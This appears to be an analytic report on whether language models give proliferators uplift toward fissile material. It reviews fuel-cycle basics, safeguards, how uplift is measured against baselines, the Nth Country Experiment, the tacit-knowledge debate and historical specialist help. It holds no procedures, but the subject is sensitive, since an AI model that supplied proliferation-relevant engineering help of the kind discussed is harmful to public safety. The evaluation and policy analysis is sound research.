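# How much language models add to nuclear proliferation: help with fuel-cycle engineering compared with specialists and published literature

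## What does a proliferator need, and what would count as help from a model?

Nuclear proliferation is the spread of nuclear weapons to states or groups that do not have them. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) counts nine states that do. A proliferator, meaning a state or group that seeks a nuclear weapon it lacks, must first obtain fissile material, which is uranium or plutonium that can sustain the chain reaction a weapon needs. Making that material is industrial work, and people learn a good part of it from books, courses and colleagues. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now also answer engineering questions, write code and work through calculations. Whether a model helps a proliferator get closer to fissile material depends on who the proliferator is and what it could have done without the model.

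### Fissile material and the fuel cycle

The scarcity of weapon-usable material is the main constraint on building nuclear weapons, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics* (2009), the Nuclear Threat Initiative's tutorial *Nuclear 101*, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2021).

The fuel cycle is the chain of industrial steps from uranium mining to spent reactor fuel. Miners extract ore, mills turn it into a concentrate, and conversion plants turn the concentrate into a gas. Enrichment plants process the gas, fabricators make fuel from the product, and reactors burn the fuel to produce electricity. The used fuel goes into storage, and some operators reprocess it to recover usable material. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation points out that all these steps belong to a peaceful nuclear industry and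 that none by itself reveals an intention to build weapons. Enrichment and reprocessing get most of the attention because mastery of either could later yield fissile material.

Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that matters for weapons and for most reactor fuel. Natural uranium is about 0.7 percent uranium-235, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which is slightly heavier. The two isotopes have almost identical chemical and physical properties, which makes separating them difficult and expensive, so the Union of Concerned Scientists treats enrichment as the main barrier on the uranium route. Most plants today use gas centrifuges linked in groups called cascades. Civil and military enrichment use the same materials, technology and expertise. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *How Do Countries Create Nuclear Weapons?*, a country that can enrich uranium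 for peaceful purposes can usually produce enough material for a weapon.

A proliferator that wants plutonium first needs a reactor, because plutonium occurs in nature only in traces. It forms when neutrons strike uranium in the fuel of a running reactor, and it stays in the used fuel, mixed with uranium and highly radioactive waste. Reprocessing separates it chemically. This is easier in principle than enrichment, since plutonium and uranium are different elements, but the radiation forces operators to work by remote control inside heavily shielded facilities. A state with power reactors already has used fuel, but not necessarily a plant that can reprocess it.

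Someone who stole the material could skip both routes. Guards, locks and inventories at the sites that hold it are meant to prevent theft, and each state is responsible for them.

### The rest of a programme

Besides knowledge, a programme needs raw materials, specialised equipment, buildings, money over many years, trained staff, an organisation that can coordinate them and, in most cases, secrecy. In *Revolution or Evolution?*, Bajema and Zarka (2025) divide weapons development into research, acquisition, production, weaponisation and delivery, and stress that a proliferator has to master every stage. Help with research does little for a proliferator that is stuck at acquisition.

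Bajema and Zarka's study drew on a year of surveys, interviews and a workshop with weapons experts, funded by the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency. They conclude that AI may make a nuclear programme more efficient but does not significantly reduce its overall cost and risk. They also identify an organisational obstacle, which is that people who can build advanced AI systems rarely work in the same teams as people who understand nuclear engineering. These conclusions rest on expert judgement. Bajema and Zarka acknowledge that there are few historical cases of AI in weapons programmes to check them against, and that fast progress in AI could soon make their assessment out of date.

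The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, held workshops with nuclear security experts in 2025. Its *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026) concludes that the principal bottleneck is access to high-quality nuclear material rather than hazardous knowledge. This is persuasive for the cases the workshops considered, which were theft from civil facilities and sabotage of them. The participants set weapons development aside, partly because assessing it requires classified information. The conclusion is too simple for a state that means to build its own enrichment plant, because obtaining material is then an engineering problem that requires knowledge, among other things.

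### What IAEA safeguards and export controls do

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses technical measures, which it calls safeguards, to verify independently that states do not misuse nuclear facilities or divert civil nuclear material to weapons. Inspectors compare a state's accounts of its material with what they find on site, and between visits they use tamper-proof seals and cameras. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) reports that in 2025 the IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications in 191 states, used nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras and verified more than 24,000 seals.

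Inspectors can check what a state has declared more easily than they can find what it hasn't. An Additional Protocol, a legal supplement that many states have accepted, gives them more information and access to more places so that they can also look for undeclared activities. For 2024, the IAEA concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use in 75 of the 137 states that had both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol. For another 61, it could conclude only that declared material remained in peaceful use, because it was still evaluating whether there was undeclared activity. Inspectors also need states to let them in. Iran has allowed almost no inspections since the American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites, as the Süddeutsche Zeitung reported in *Iran gegen Wiederaufnahme von Inspektionen*.

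Export controls act earlier, on the purchase of equipment and know-how. The main international arrangement is the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a group of 48 governments. The Nuclear Suppliers Group (2026) describes two sets of guidelines. One covers items made especially for nuclear use and requires IAEA safeguards in the receiving country. The other covers dual-use goods, which also have ordinary industrial uses. Both extend to technology and software, and exporters should take particular care with anything for enrichment or reprocessing. The guidelines are not legally binding. Each government applies them through its own law and makes its own licensing decisions.

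Both systems make proliferation harder to hide, though neither makes it impossible. Allison and Herzog explain that monitoring has long concentrated on fissile material because enrichment and reprocessing tend to need large plants or to leave detectable traces, while the later work on a weapon is much harder to observe. A proliferator who gets advice on how a process works, from a model or any other source, still has to avoid detection.

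### Three kinds of actor

A state with a nuclear industry has engineers, regulators, suppliers and perhaps an enrichment plant. A decision to build weapons would be mostly political, and the state's main worry would be detection. Its specialists would learn little about the basics from a language model, but it might save them time. Such a state can also train or adapt models on its own technical records, which other proliferators can't do. The experts Bajema and Zarka interviewed expected capable states to gain the most from AI for this reason.

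A state without a nuclear industry lacks nearly everything it needs. It may have good universities and competent chemical or mechanical engineers, but nobody who has run a cascade or a reprocessing line. A model might usefully answer more questions for such a state than for any other proliferator, but the state also needs more things that a model can't supply, starting with export-controlled equipment and experienced staff.

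Non-state groups need the same things but have fewer resources, no territory in which to build a conspicuous plant and no civil programme to explain their purchases. Theft of material is the more realistic worry for them, and experts at the Frontier Model Forum's workshops named theft of usable material and sabotage of a nuclear facility as the two gravest outcomes. Bajema and Zarka report a common view among their experts that an actor that needs AI for basic technical questions is probably unable to put the answers into practice. That seems right for a small group with no laboratory, but less obviously so for a ministry that can hire specialists and is trying to work out which ones it needs.

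To be a threat, an actor must want a nuclear weapon as well as be able to build one. Most states that could make fissile material have not tried to build bombs with it, and a better language model would not change their reasons for holding back.

### Uplift depends on the baseline

Uplift is the capability an actor gains from a model beyond what it would have had without it. The baseline is what the actor could do without the model, using literature, search engines, ordinary software and any specialists it can reach. If capability means the chance of completing some task, then

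uplift = P(success with baseline and model) − P(success with baseline alone).

The second term matters as much as the first. Suppose the same person attempts a legitimate engineering exercise that has a correct answer, using different resources each time. The figures below are invented to show the arithmetic and do not describe any real model.

| What the person already has | Success without the model | Success with the model | Uplift |
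|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5% | 45% | 40 points |
| A search engine | 30% | 55% | 25 points |
| A technical library | 45% | 60% | 15 points |
| A hired specialist | 80% | 82% | 2 points |

Every row describes the same model, but someone could accurately quote the first row to raise the alarm or the last to dismiss the problem. The right row depends on what the actor already has. The first row assumes the actor has nothing, which is almost never true, so it overstates how much the model helps. Many proliferators have a search engine but no specialist.

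The table also shows how far the model can substitute for the specialist, which people easily confuse with uplift. This person reaches 45 percent with the model alone and 80 percent with the specialist alone. A model might greatly help a team that can't recruit an expert, even if it would add almost nothing to a team that already has one.

Researchers have run into the same difficulty when measuring uplift with experiments, mostly outside the nuclear field. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 people who had run human uplift studies, which usually assign participants at random to attempt tasks with or without AI. Some comparison groups had basic internet search, while others had alternative software or access to human experts. In biology, Zhang, Knight and colleagues, in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, defined uplift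 as doing better than with internet-only resources. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse, compares models with public tools and notes that earlier evaluations disagreed about baselines and about who counts as a non-expert.

The baseline for measuring how much a model helps also changes over time. As AI spreads into everyday software and freely downloadable models improve, working without the model no longer means working without AI. One expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues worried that each new model would add only a little to a rising baseline, so nobody would notice how far absolute capability had risen. Developers need to measure that small increase when deciding whether to release a model, but governments judging the overall danger need an older baseline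 to measure the total rise.

Researchers have to narrow a scenario to make it testable, so finding no uplift on one pathway does not rule out uplift on the others. Exam scores also don't measure whether someone could get a plant running.

### Novices, experts and what text can carry

Much of the public debate concerns novices. Anthropic said it added protections to one of its models because it could no longer rule out uplift to people with basic STEM backgrounds, and its early work concentrated on biological weapons. Bajema and Zarka reserve the word "uplift" for help to novices and use "raising the ceiling" for making already skilled and well-funded actors more capable. Here "uplift" covers both, because the formula applies to experts and beginners alike.

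For fissile material, the help models could give to people who are already skilled deserves more attention than the debate gives it. An engineering team with a plant, or the means to build one, may be able to use a modest improvement straight away, while a novice would still lack a plant even with excellent answers. Small gains for such a team could therefore matter more than large gains for an amateur, though they are harder to detect in a test because the team scores well without help.

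How much a model can pass on depends partly on the kind of knowledge. Explicit knowledge is what people can record in text, drawings or code. Tacit knowledge is the skill and judgement that come from practice, such as recognising that a machine is about to fail or knowing which step in a procedure tolerates a shortcut. Text conveys tacit knowledge poorly, and historians dispute how much a lack of it slowed past nuclear programmes.

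Researchers disagree about whether language models change this. Allison and Herzog argue that models may help across the fuel cycle and lower tacit-knowledge barriers, because they can guide less experienced staff through problems. They also present the sceptical case, which they attribute to Montgomery, that states may struggle to absorb new technology into nuclear programmes, as they did with earlier hardware that demanded skill and strong institutions. They respond that general-purpose AI is already so widespread that states will probably have people who know how to use it. This response addresses skill in using AI but not skill in running a plant, which was the larger part of the objection. Bajema and Zarka take a middle position, arguing that AI can record experts' insights and suggest where a fault may lie but cannot replace an experienced technician's manual skill and judgement.

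### How a model differs from a library or a simulator

A library holds documents that a reader can check, but the reader has to find the right one, understand it and apply it to their own problem. A language model does some of that work. It learns patterns from a very large amount of text, generates an answer fitted to the question at the level the user asks for, and takes follow-up questions. But the user can't be sure that anyone ever wrote or tested what the answer contains. Models sometimes produce fluent falsehoods, usually called hallucinations, and the people who most need the help are the least able to spot them. Simulation software calculates how a physical system behaves from equations and input data, and engineers can test its results against measurements. A language model on its own may describe such a calculation convincingly without having performed it.

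An agent, which is a language model running in a loop with tools, narrows these gaps. It can search documents, write and execute code, operate other programs, read the results and try again. With access to a library it can work from real sources, and with a simulator it can compute answers that the bare model would have guessed. The sources may still be wrong, the inputs may be unsuitable, and everything the agent does remains digital unless somebody connects it to equipment. Agents also complicate the baseline, since a user who already owns the simulation software should have it both with and without the agent. For that user, the agent adds the labour and skill of operating the software, which a junior engineer would often have provided.

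## How far has published literature taken nuclear programmes?

Almost every proliferator can use published literature, so any estimate of what a language model adds depends on what people have already done by reading. The best-known test of this took place in the 1960s at the US weapons laboratory in Livermore, California. People still cite it as proof that public information is enough, but it concerned designing a weapon, which is a different problem from making fissile material.

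### The Nth Country Experiment

After France tested a bomb in 1960, American analysts began to worry about the "Nth country problem", the possibility that an unknown number of other states might follow. Most public knowledge of the laboratory's response comes from documents that the National Security Archive (2025), a research institute in Washington, obtained from the US government.

In the spring of 1964 the laboratory asked two physicists who had just finished their doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a credible nuclear weapon from public sources. Robert Selden joined them in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year for a regular job at the laboratory. In the exercise, they were working for a small country that wanted a few weapons powerful enough to affect its foreign relations.

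The physicists could read anything unclassified and ask for unclassified computing and other technical support, but they had to avoid classified information. A committee oversaw them but communicated with them only in writing, because the managers feared that a raised eyebrow in a meeting might reveal whether an idea was right.

The managers expected the work to take a year, but it took three. Dobson and Selden finished their final draft report in December 1966, after about three person-years. In April 1967 the design went through what the laboratory called a hypothetical test, in which nobody built or detonated anything.

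### Did the design work?

The laboratory considered the experiment a success, and the State Department notified officials that the physicists had achieved a "workable" design. Dobson later recalled that James Frank, the veteran weapons designer who edited the summary report, had told them the device would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima.

Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, doubts that the released documents show this. He quotes two specialists who reviewed the design for the laboratory. They made detailed calculations with computer programs that the physicists did not have, and their results disagreed with two of the physicists' figures. They also thought the physicists' confidence in the expected explosive force was unwarranted. Wellerstein adds that the remark about Hiroshima was recalled decades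 later and could cover a wide range of outcomes. His own hunch is that the explosive force would have been a few kilotons at most.

He is right about the evidence. The public record shows that the laboratory called the design a success, but not that the weapon would have worked. The conclusions that might settle that question are still secret.

Even if the design was good, the result is weaker evidence about published literature than people often assume. When someone at a briefing asked whether any three physicists could have done it, Frank suggested not. The laboratory selected its recruits strictly, and he placed these three in the top quartile of American physics PhDs. They also had salaries, a laboratory library, computers and staff to run calculations for them. An appendix to their report discussed possible security leaks in the open literature and at the laboratory, but government reviewers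 blacked out the details. The baseline was therefore public text used by unusually able readers with the support of a large institution. There was only one team, and no comparison group worked without some of those advantages.

The experiment's largest omission was fissile material. It assumed that the country would have the material, as well as the factories and workshops to turn it into a weapon. One appendix estimated that producing the material would be the main expense, and that annual running costs would include the salaries of several hundred people. Three physicists could do the part of the programme that the laboratory tested because the rules assumed that other people would do the rest. The experiment therefore provides almost no evidence about whether published literature is enough for enrichment or reprocessing. Selden, discussing terrorism decades later, thought a group could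 succeed only if it was technically very capable and had a lot of resources.

### The case for tacit knowledge

In briefings after the experiment, Frank recalled a common post-war belief that someone could take the secret of the bomb to another country on a few pieces of paper. He thought most technical people would disagree, because understanding is much harder to transfer than blueprints. *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) makes a historical case for this view. It argues that weapons development depends on tacit knowledge, so if the last designers retired without training successors, a later generation would have to do something closer to reinventing the weapons than copying them. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) likewise counts the erosion of tacit knowledge among the things that would make disarmament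 hard to reverse.

*Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, Mackenzie and Spinardi's summary of their evidence for newspaper readers, draws partly on the original American project. Physicists expected that designing the bomb would be simple once they had the material, and Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the Los Alamos laboratory because the job would be too easy. Los Alamos ended up with several thousand staff, many working on engineering problems the physicists had underestimated.

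More evidence comes from countries that tried to copy the American bomb. In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos who spied for the Soviet Union, passed on a detailed description of the design. Soviet scientists were among the best in Europe and had Stalin's full backing, yet they needed four years to reproduce it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. Britain, which had sent scientists to Los Alamos, also took longer than the Americans had.

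MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed weapons designers at Los Alamos and Livermore. The designers stressed that their simulation programs, the most explicit form of their knowledge, did not remove the need for human judgement. The United States had no more than a few dozen fully experienced designers.

The copying cases look like the strongest evidence that tacit knowledge matters, because the copiers had the documents and still struggled. But MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge that the Soviet Union also had to build an industry to produce plutonium in a country devastated by war. Nobody can say how much of the four years was due to that work and how much to missing know-how. The interviews are limited because they concern the upkeep of a sophisticated arsenal, and because the people interviewed had reason to think their own judgement irreplaceable. Spinardi (1998), in *Nuclear Weapons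 Experts*, accepts that the content and importance of tacit knowledge are always open to dispute, and that the disagreements tend to follow people's interests. MacKenzie and Spinardi also allow that someone willing to take short cuts might put together a crude device reasonably quickly.

Livermore's early history comes closer to a fair test of how much tacit knowledge matters. The United States founded the laboratory in 1952 as a second design centre, with access to everything Los Alamos had written down. Dennis reports in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* that its first two tests failed badly. A shortage of documents, money or industry cannot explain these failures. But the case does not isolate the effect of tacit knowledge, because Livermore was deliberately trying designs unlike those of Los Alamos, and new designs fail more often than copies.

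Dennis concludes that a programme without tacit knowledge will probably fail more often at first, cost more and take longer, but will not necessarily stop. He reports that American laboratories need roughly ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a capable weapons designer.

He also shows that a task can come to require less tacit knowledge over time. Copying DNA once depended on a technician with "golden hands", but laboratories now buy a machine and train people to use it. Historical evidence may therefore overstate how hard a task is today, particularly when the task relies on general industrial skills that have since improved.

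### The case that enrichment needs little outside help

In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), R. Scott Kemp, an MIT nuclear engineer who once advised the State Department on non-proliferation, argues that nearly all states could now develop a basic gas centrifuge for enriching uranium without foreign assistance and without materials that export controls can block. He draws on the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries and on formerly secret American and British government studies.

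Kemp told MIT News' *3 Questions* that his research had included conversations with technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran. He concluded that technology had once been a real barrier, but that this barrier disappeared during the 1970s and 1980s. Engineering and manufacturing tools that were state of the art in the 1950s, when the United States set its non-proliferation policy, had become ordinary. He thought the existing policies would not have stopped the programmes he studied.

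If Kemp is right, supply controls are weaker than governments assume, and efforts to change what states want matter more. His own cases support the second claim, since many of the more than a dozen countries that developed centrifuges independently, including Italy and Sweden, never built a weapon. Jenkins, in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, notes that American specialists have argued since 1945 over whether to restrict technology or influence demand for the bomb, and doubts that a single article will end the dispute.

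Twenty countries make a broad sample, but a count of states that developed a centrifuge does not establish how long each would need to produce a useful quantity of material in an enrichment plant, or how many would give up on the way. Gaurav Kampani, a contributor to McAllister, Chase and colleagues (2013), *Roundtable, Volume VI, No. 3*, observed that Iran was still struggling to master enrichment after nearly 25 years. Iran's difficulties don't refute Kemp, since its opponents reportedly sabotaged its equipment during part of that time, but they do suggest that enrichment can be "within reach" and still take decades.

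Supply controls can also be worth keeping even if they would not stop a competent state. Kemp himself says that technology barriers can make a badly organised state's problems worse.

### Where the two arguments conflict

Much of the apparent conflict arises because these sources discuss different tasks. MacKenzie and Spinardi write mainly about designing and making weapons, whereas Kemp writes about centrifuges for enriching uranium. Both arguments could be correct, since a state could find centrifuges manageable and weapons difficult. The Nth Country Experiment concerned a third task, designing a weapon on paper, so it cannot support Kemp's claim about enrichment. Similarly, the difficulties of experienced weapons designers are a poor reason to feel reassured about centrifuges.

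Both sides describe states that had to work things out again for themselves, but MacKenzie and Spinardi emphasise how slow this was, while Kemp emphasises how many states managed it. Engineers who develop a centrifuge without foreign help still acquire tacit knowledge, because they build something, watch it fail and try again. Kemp's history is therefore evidence that states can do without foreign teachers, but not that they can learn everything from documents without practical experience.

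The arguments do conflict over Iraq. MacKenzie and Spinardi point out that Iraq was unusually successful at buying equipment, but needed time to learn how to operate it and had not solved the problem of producing fissile material by its defeat in 1991. They attribute this to a shortage of skill. Kemp suggests that Iraq may instead be an example of a state whose political and bureaucratic institutions could not run a research programme.

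### Management as the explanation for failure

Hymans (2012), in *Achieving nuclear ambitions*, generalises the institutional explanation. He starts from the pattern that weapons projects became slower and failed more often even as the published literature grew and the technology aged, which is odd if knowledge is the main barrier. McAllister and colleagues set out his figures. Seven states began serious weapons projects between the 1940s and the 1960s, and all succeeded, in seven years on average. Of the ten projects since 1970, only those of South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea had succeeded when Hymans wrote, and the average rose to seventeen years. Six others had failed and Iran's was unresolved.

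Hymans attributes much of the decline to bad management. He argues that projects run well when leaders give scientists ample resources, let them control their own work and win their commitment, usually by appealing to national pride. Strong state institutions discourage leaders from meddling. Where power is personal and arbitrary, leaders interfere, set political deadlines or put favourites in charge, and the scientists become demoralised. In *You Can't Always Get What You Want*, a review of the book, Hibbs (2013) agrees that how leaders organise and manage their nuclear assets will probably determine whether they succeed. Hymans doesn't claim that management is the only cause, and in an interview about the book, *Jacques E. C. Hymans* (Keck 2012), he acknowledges governments' efforts with export controls and inspections.

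Hymans mainly contrasts China with Iraq. In China, General Nie Rongzhen protected the scientists from political interference, and the project succeeded. In Iraq, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law took control of the programme in 1987 and, by Hymans's account, stifled it.

The critics in the roundtable accept that management matters but question how much it explains. Kampani objects that Saddam largely left his scientists alone from 1981 to 1987 and they still made little progress. He blames a shortage of trained people, a weak industrial base, and a chief scientist who restricted how his staff shared information. He also asks why the same government succeeded with missiles and chemical weapons. Matthew Fuhrmann, a political scientist, notes that the Soviet Union had the type of government whose project should have failed under Hymans's theory, yet it ran the second most efficient project in history.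 Hymans replies that institutions create tendencies and that capable individuals can sometimes overcome them. This makes the theory more plausible but also harder to test, since its defenders can attribute any exception to a good manager.

Another reason for caution about the figures is that the states that tried after 1970 were not a random selection. Michael Chase, another contributor, observes that the countries most likely to succeed quickly are well-run ones such as Japan and South Korea, which rely on American protection. If most capable states chose not to try, the success rate among the rest would fall even if programmes were becoming easier. The seventeen-year average also comes from only three successes, one of which was fairly quick.

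Hymans's evidence undermines the idea that more published knowledge leads directly to faster programmes. But it cannot show that knowledge made no difference, because nobody knows how the failed projects would have gone with less of it. For the uplift formula, the history provides data on success with the literature but none on success without it.

The Nth Country reviewers noted that the physicists had passed over a quicker option partly because they found the harder one more interesting. The reviewers thought this natural for scientists, but remarked that a government might have cared more about quick results.

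### What secrecy did to the public record

American law treats nuclear weapons design information as secret from the moment someone creates it. Dobson, Pipkorn and Selden therefore needed security clearances, even though their project was meant to use only unclassified sources. When the laboratory briefed officials, the only unclassified facts about the experiment were that the physicists had used only public sources and that they had succeeded. The reviewers' doubts were secret, so the most alarming part could circulate without those qualifications.

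The Energy Department partly declassified the summary report in 1995, according to the National Security Archive's *1960s "Nth Country Experiment" Foreshadows Today's* (2003). Its reviewers removed the main conclusions, most of the design, the bibliography and every discussion of the public literature that the physicists had consulted. Anyone could have found those publications in a library, but the reviewers evidently thought the list of which ones had helped was worth protecting. That was sensible, because an expert's selection greatly helps a reader facing thousands of documents, even if every document on the list is public.

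Disclosure has been uneven from the beginning. Dennis notes that the Smyth Report, the official account the US government published in 1945, contains much on one of the two wartime bombs and little on the other. Decisions about what to withhold are not always consistent either. The National Security Archive has appealed against cuts to a second report on the experiment, arguing that the department may have withheld facts it had already released in the first.

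The public record also contains mistakes, including several about the Nth Country Experiment. The Guardian's 2003 article about it was headlined "How Two Students Built an A-Bomb", but there were three participants in all, they had finished their doctorates, and they built nothing. Wellerstein dates the declassification to 2003, eight years later than the Archive does. MacKenzie and Spinardi's newspaper article gives the wrong name for the journal that had just published their research. These errors are harmless, and anyone can correct them by comparing sources. A technical error on a classified subject is much harder to catch, because the people who would recognise it aren't allowed to point it out.

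Failures are less well documented than successes. Governments announce successful tests but have little reason to document abandoned work, and engineers usually write up the version that worked. One of Livermore's first tests failed to bring down the tower that held the device, and the team tried to pull it down with a jeep. That detail survives because observers from Los Alamos, a rival laboratory, recorded it. Failed national programmes are even harder to reconstruct. Dennis thinks that intelligence agencies misjudged Iraq's level of skill, and historians usually have less evidence than those agencies do.

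Published accounts that omit failures leave a serious gap for someone learning to do something difficult. A description of the final method does not show how many attempts came before it, or which small departures would ruin the result. Wellerstein makes a similar point about weapons design, where American and Soviet confidence rested on thousands of test explosions.

### What a model can learn from this record

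A language model trained on public text starts from the same uneven record. Its training data will include a great deal of physics, general engineering and nuclear history, but much less about work that governments classified or nobody wrote down. The model may also learn the exaggerated version of an event more thoroughly than the accurate one, because newspapers and websites repeat a striking headline far more often than a heavily censored technical review.

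Gaps in the published record limit a model less than they might seem to. The Nth Country physicists also worked from incomplete public sources and filled at least some of the gaps by reasoning. Much of their work was finding, understanding and combining relevant publications, which language models do quickly. Censors who delete a bibliography can't prevent a capable reader from compiling a new one, and a model may make that easier. If Kemp is right that enrichment now depends mostly on ordinary engineering, the well-documented part of the record also matters more than the secret part.

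Dobson and Selden thought their design was credible without a test, but experienced specialists found reasons to doubt it, using programs and data that had never been public. A model trained on public text has no access to these unless someone provides them, and a proliferator who relies on such a model may be as confident as the two physicists were, with nobody to review the work.

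## How much have human specialists helped?

The committee that oversaw the Livermore physicists knew enough to warn them about bad ideas, but the rules of the experiment forbade it. Many real programmes have looked for specialists who were free to give such warnings. Some got them from a friendly government and others hired them privately. Their help is part of the baseline for judging a language model.

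### What an experienced person brings

An engineer who has run a plant can look at a machine that isn't working, ask the operator what changed, and often identify the cause. Written instructions mostly describe how the machine should behave, so they help less when it fails. The engineer can also demonstrate a procedure, watch someone try it, and correct mistakes that person hasn't noticed.

Much of a specialist's value comes from telling people what to ignore. A team working from the literature has to take every published approach and every odd reading seriously until it can rule it out. Someone who has done the job before knows which approaches waste years and which readings are harmless. Specialists also know other specialists and firms, and they train others, so their influence can continue after they leave.

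Kroenig (2009) argues in *Importing the Bomb* that help from an advanced nuclear state gives the recipient proven designs, reduces trial and error, saves money, and lets the recipient get far before other governments react. Having people on site matters most for reducing trial and error. When China provided Pakistan with enrichment technology in the early 1980s, Chinese technicians stayed until the plant was fully operational.

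Specialists have drawbacks too. They are scarce, their governments can recall them, and intelligence services watch them. They may also be wrong or have something to sell.

### Centrifuge expertise after the Second World War

After the Second World War, the Soviet Union put captured German and Austrian scientists to work on its nuclear programme. One group, under the German physicist Max Steenbeck, developed a gas centrifuge. Gernot Zippe, an Austrian in the group, left the Soviet Union in 1956 without his notes and found that Western researchers were well behind. Between 1958 and 1960 he reproduced the work at the University of Virginia, largely from memory, under a US government contract. The European enrichment industry later drew on the same work.

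Zippe brought the West knowledge that no Western library held, and his is one of the clearest cases in the history of enrichment of how much one person can contribute. But he worked at a university that had good workshops and had studied centrifuges for years, and he still needed about two years to repeat what he had already done. Kemp found that many countries developed centrifuges independently, which also suggests that expertise like Zippe's saves time but isn't indispensable.

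### Help from one government to another

The largest transfers were between states. According to Kroenig, the Soviet Union supplied China with major components for enrichment and reprocessing plants from 1958 to 1960 and trained Chinese technicians. The help then stopped and the Soviet advisers left, but the Chinese staff kept whatever they had learned, and China tested a weapon in 1964.

In 1958 Israel had an atomic energy commission and a small research reactor. Over the next seven years France built Israel a large reactor and a reprocessing plant, trained its scientists at French facilities and let Israelis observe French weapons tests. By 1967 Israel had assembled its first weapon.

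Both countries received equipment, designs and teachers together, so nobody can say how much the teachers contributed. Both also had capable scientists and leaders who badly wanted the programs to succeed.

### Pakistan and the Khan network

Abdul Qadeer Khan was a Pakistani metallurgist who worked in the Netherlands in the 1970s for a contractor to Urenco, a European enrichment company. He took centrifuge plans back to Pakistan and became head of its enrichment programme. Montgomery writes in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies* that the plans were incomplete and inaccurate, did not explain the designers' choices, and were for a design Urenco had already abandoned.

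Montgomery cites an estimate by Kemp that Pakistan took six years to complete its centrifuge, while countries that worked independently took two years on average. The independent programmes attempted simpler machines, so the comparison isn't entirely fair. But the difference suggests that a weaker programme with documents from a more advanced one can take on work it isn't ready for. Pakistan was also delayed because its plutonium and enrichment programmes competed with each other and hardly anyone supervised Khan.

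Pakistan succeeded anyway, but it also had help from China. According to Kroenig, China gave it enrichment technology and technicians, a weapon design, and a significant quantity of highly enriched uranium. Khan and his papers were therefore only part of the help Pakistan received.

From 1987 to 2002, Khan and his associates sold equipment and documents to Iran, Libya and North Korea, but gave them little of the sustained teaching that China had given Pakistan. Khan later said that the Iranians and Libyans "didn't have the required infrastructure, the trained manpower or technical know-how". He had reasons to play down his role, but Montgomery reaches a similar conclusion from the slow progress of both countries' programmes.

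North Korea did better with its purchases because it soon began manufacturing for itself. But its first nuclear test, in 2006, used plutonium, so the network did not make that test happen sooner. Montgomery accepts that the enrichment technology has probably increased North Korea's stockpile since then.

### Libya and Iraq

Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a political scientist at the University of Oslo, reconstructed the Libyan and Iraqi programmes from archives and interviews with scientists and officials. Her book *Unclear Physics* (2016) finds that Iraq almost developed nuclear weapons while Libya did not come close, according to a summary by VCDNP (2017), a research centre in Vienna. Asmussen notes in a Norwegian review of the book, also titled *Unclear Physics*, that both programmes had ample money and received international assistance, some of it from the IAEA.

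Libya's case suggests that documents, equipment and money are not enough for a nuclear weapons programme to succeed. The Soviet Union gave Libya civil nuclear aid from 1975 to 1986, according to the Rising Powers Initiative's description of Fuhrmann's book *Atomic Assistance*. Khan's network later sold Libya enrichment equipment and a weapon design. Libya still had not produced any weapons material when it agreed to give up its programme in 2003.

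Arms Control Today's *November 2016 Books of Note* (2016) summarises Braut-Hegghammer's argument that Saddam Hussein and Muammar Gaddafi weakened state institutions to secure their own power, which left neither able to manage his nuclear programme or monitor its progress. Such a leader can pay for specialists but can't tell whether they are achieving anything. Montgomery adds that Libya may not have wanted the bomb very much, because it may have seen the programme partly as a bargaining chip. The Libyan case cannot establish whether weak institutions or low motivation mattered more.

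Iraq began with civil nuclear imports from France, Italy and Brazil between 1975 and 1981. Israel bombed Iraq's main reactor in 1981, and Iraq turned to enrichment in secret. In the late 1980s, a few German engineers with experience in the European centrifuge industry sold Iraq advice and documents. Their help advanced its centrifuge work, but Iraq had no working centrifuge plant when the Gulf War began in 1991.

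Miller (2022), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, relies on Braut-Hegghammer's research to judge that Iraq was probably only a few years from a rudimentary weapon by then. That is compatible with its record of bad management, since such a programme can still get close if it has enough people, money and time. The engineers seem to have shortened one part of the work, and Iraq had far more trained staff than Libya to apply what they said.

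### Kroenig's estimate

Kroenig tried to measure the average effect of assistance, which case studies can't show. He used data on 156 countries from 1945 to 2000, with one observation per country per year. He defines sensitive nuclear assistance as another state helping to design or build weapons, supplying a significant quantity of weapons-grade material, or helping to construct an enrichment or reprocessing plant that could produce such material. He required at least two sources for each case of assistance.

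Twelve countries received such help. Three of them (China, Israel and Pakistan) had nuclear weapons by 2000, compared with six of the other 144. Recipients differed from other states in many ways, so Kroenig used a Cox proportional hazards model, a standard method for studying how long it takes until an event happens. In simplified form,

risk in a given year = baseline risk × exp(b × assistance + effects of other factors).

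Assistance equals 1 if the state has ever received sensitive help and 0 otherwise. The other factors include wealth, industrial capacity, military rivalries, alliances with nuclear powers and the type of government. Kroenig estimates b, the coefficient on assistance, at 2.093. Since exp(2.093) is about 8.1, recipients had roughly eight times the yearly risk of acquiring weapons, which he reports as an increase of 711 percent.

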